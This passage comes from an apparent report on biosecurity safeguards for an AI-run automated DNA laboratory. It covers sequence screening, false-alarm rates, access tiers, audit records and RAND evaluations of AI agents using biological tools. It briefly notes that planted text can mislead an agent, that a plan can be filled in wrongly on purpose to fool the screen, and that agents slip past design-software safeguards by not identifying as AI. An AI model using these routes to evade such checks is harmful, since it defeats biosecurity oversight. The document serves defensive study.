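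Even then, the screen has to examine the sequence as well as the procedure, because the same procedure can make many different strands. For the storage run, AutoDNA reasonably reused a synthesis procedure from its own records. Commercial DNA suppliers have some experience with screening sequences because their industry already regulates itself. A laboratory that makes its own DNA has no supplier to check the order, so it must screen the sequences itself.

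Delley and colleagues propose such a check for VERID, their system for automated laboratories. An automatic reviewer would send protocols that need screening to a biosecurity gateway, which would be separate from the simulation that catches pipetting errors. The gateway would consider what a sequence is likely to do as well as whether it resembles something on a list.

*PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a set of tools for AI agents that design changes to genomes. The software screens each design before releasing any protocol. It produced the expected result on all eight test designs, passing four ordinary therapies, refusing or flagging three hazards and sending one design for review. But the developers used the same eight designs to specify how the rules should behave, so the test shows only that the software follows its own specification. Even if the four therapies had been a random sample of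 legitimate work, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 53%. The rates of false alarms and missed hazards on new designs are unknown.

*BioFirewall* (2026) is another design-stage screen, and its stated limits show what a laboratory would still have to provide. The software starts from a structured plan and does not cover the step that turns a user's request into that plan. If another program fills in the plan wrongly, by accident or on purpose, the screen evaluates the wrong experiment. The operator decides how strict the screen is and assigns users to access tiers. *BioFirewall* does not control what happens in the laboratory after a design has passed and received a "passport".

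### The cost of false alarms

Most people who request experiments are honest, so even an accurate screen will mostly stop legitimate work. Suppose a share $b$ of requests is harmful. The screen flags a share $s$ of the harmful requests and a share $f$ of the legitimate ones. The share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

$$P = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the screen flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones, then

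$$P = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

About 105 honest researchers would have to wait for each harmful request the screen caught. The inputs behind this figure are invented, and the true share of harmful requests could be much lower, which would raise the ratio.

The laboratory can reduce the burden by flagging fewer requests, but it will then miss more of the dangerous ones. Exempting routine work is probably better. For example, a standard test on a registered sample could go ahead without review, while anything that makes a new sequence would get a full check. Researchers doing unusual biology would still face delays, and they may have the strongest scientific reasons for using the system.

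### Who may ask, and who approved

A laboratory can set different access rules for different users. A student account might run only a fixed set of experiments, while a researcher with approval from a biosafety committee could request more. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, suggests similar tiers of access for biological data, so that only legitimate scientists get the datasets most open to misuse. Axios notes the objection that restricting data that is now public could slow science.

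In a laboratory, the burden would fall unevenly. A university biologist can provide an institutional address and a committee's approval within a day. An independent researcher, or someone at a small institution abroad, may have neither and would wait longest, although a remote laboratory would be most useful to them.

According to *Safe-SDL*, Emerald Cloud Lab already authenticates its users and checks commands against authorized definitions of experiments. Allowing only authorized experiments is a strong control, but it would defeat much of AutoDNA's purpose, which is to devise procedures that nobody has defined in advance.

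The rules are also mostly voluntary. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, warns that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. It relays a proposal for cloud laboratories to verify who their customers are and to form a security consortium, modelled on the one for commercial gene synthesis. Without an agreement like this, a careful laboratory pays for screening, while a customer it refuses can try a less careful one.

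Access rules can't replace screening, because they identify the account that requests an experiment, not the source of the idea. If planted text misleads an agent or somebody steals a user's password, the experiment runs under the name of an honest, approved user.

Turner also recommends good records of who authorized the work. A useful record must connect the user's request, the exact procedure, the screening result, the approver's name and the commands that ran. This is more complicated in AutoDNA than in a laboratory with one user because the hardware agent combines programs from several people so that they can share instruments. In one test with parallel procedures, this cut the total time from 1,435 minutes to 399. Once programs are combined, a log of instrument movements alone may not show whose experiment a movement belonged to.

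Software can collect most of this automatically, so keeping records takes researchers less time than screening does. The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality, because the records would contain unpublished ideas and a list of the laboratory's most sensitive work, which an intruder or a competitor would want.

### RAND's evidence on barriers and measurement

As an alternative to screening in the laboratory, developers can build safeguards into the software that people use to design biological experiments. In the RAND report *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined whether such software could stop AI agents from helping non-experts use it. They found the safeguards ineffective against today's agents, largely because the safeguards could not rely on models to identify themselves as AI systems.

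This result is discouraging for efforts to solve the problem in the design software, but screening in a laboratory could still work. AutoDNA's operators already know that an AI system writes the plans, so they don't have to detect one. They can also verify the human user, and they control the reagents and the machines. The result still suggests that the screen should examine the sequence and the instrument code that the laboratory is about to use, rather than depend on an agent's own description of the experiment.

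A laboratory would also want to know how much its agents add to what a user can do. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses RAND's evaluations to show that the answer depends heavily on how testers define, design, run, score and document the test. For instance, a test in which an expert operates the agent can't show what a novice would achieve, and a good written plan doesn't prove that the experiment would work.

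In another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could manage their first interactions with biological software, which could lower the expertise that users need. They recommend further tests of whether agents can produce designs with it. The result is easy to overread, because getting software to run is much less than producing a working design, which is still far from a finished experiment.

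Existing question sets may not help much either. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about the models. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly is

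$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is difficulty, not the share of harmful requests. When $\theta$ equals $b$, the chance is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. For a model already four units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%, which a test would hardly detect. A flat score on easy questions can therefore hide real progress. Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real risks.

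Turner wants evaluations of what users can do with the complete AutoDNA system, including whether its screen correctly classifies risky and prohibited experiments before they run. A study of users could give novices harmless tasks that need similar skills and randomly assign some of the novices to work without AutoDNA. A separate test of the screen would need many legitimate requests as well as prohibited ones, so that it also measures false alarms.
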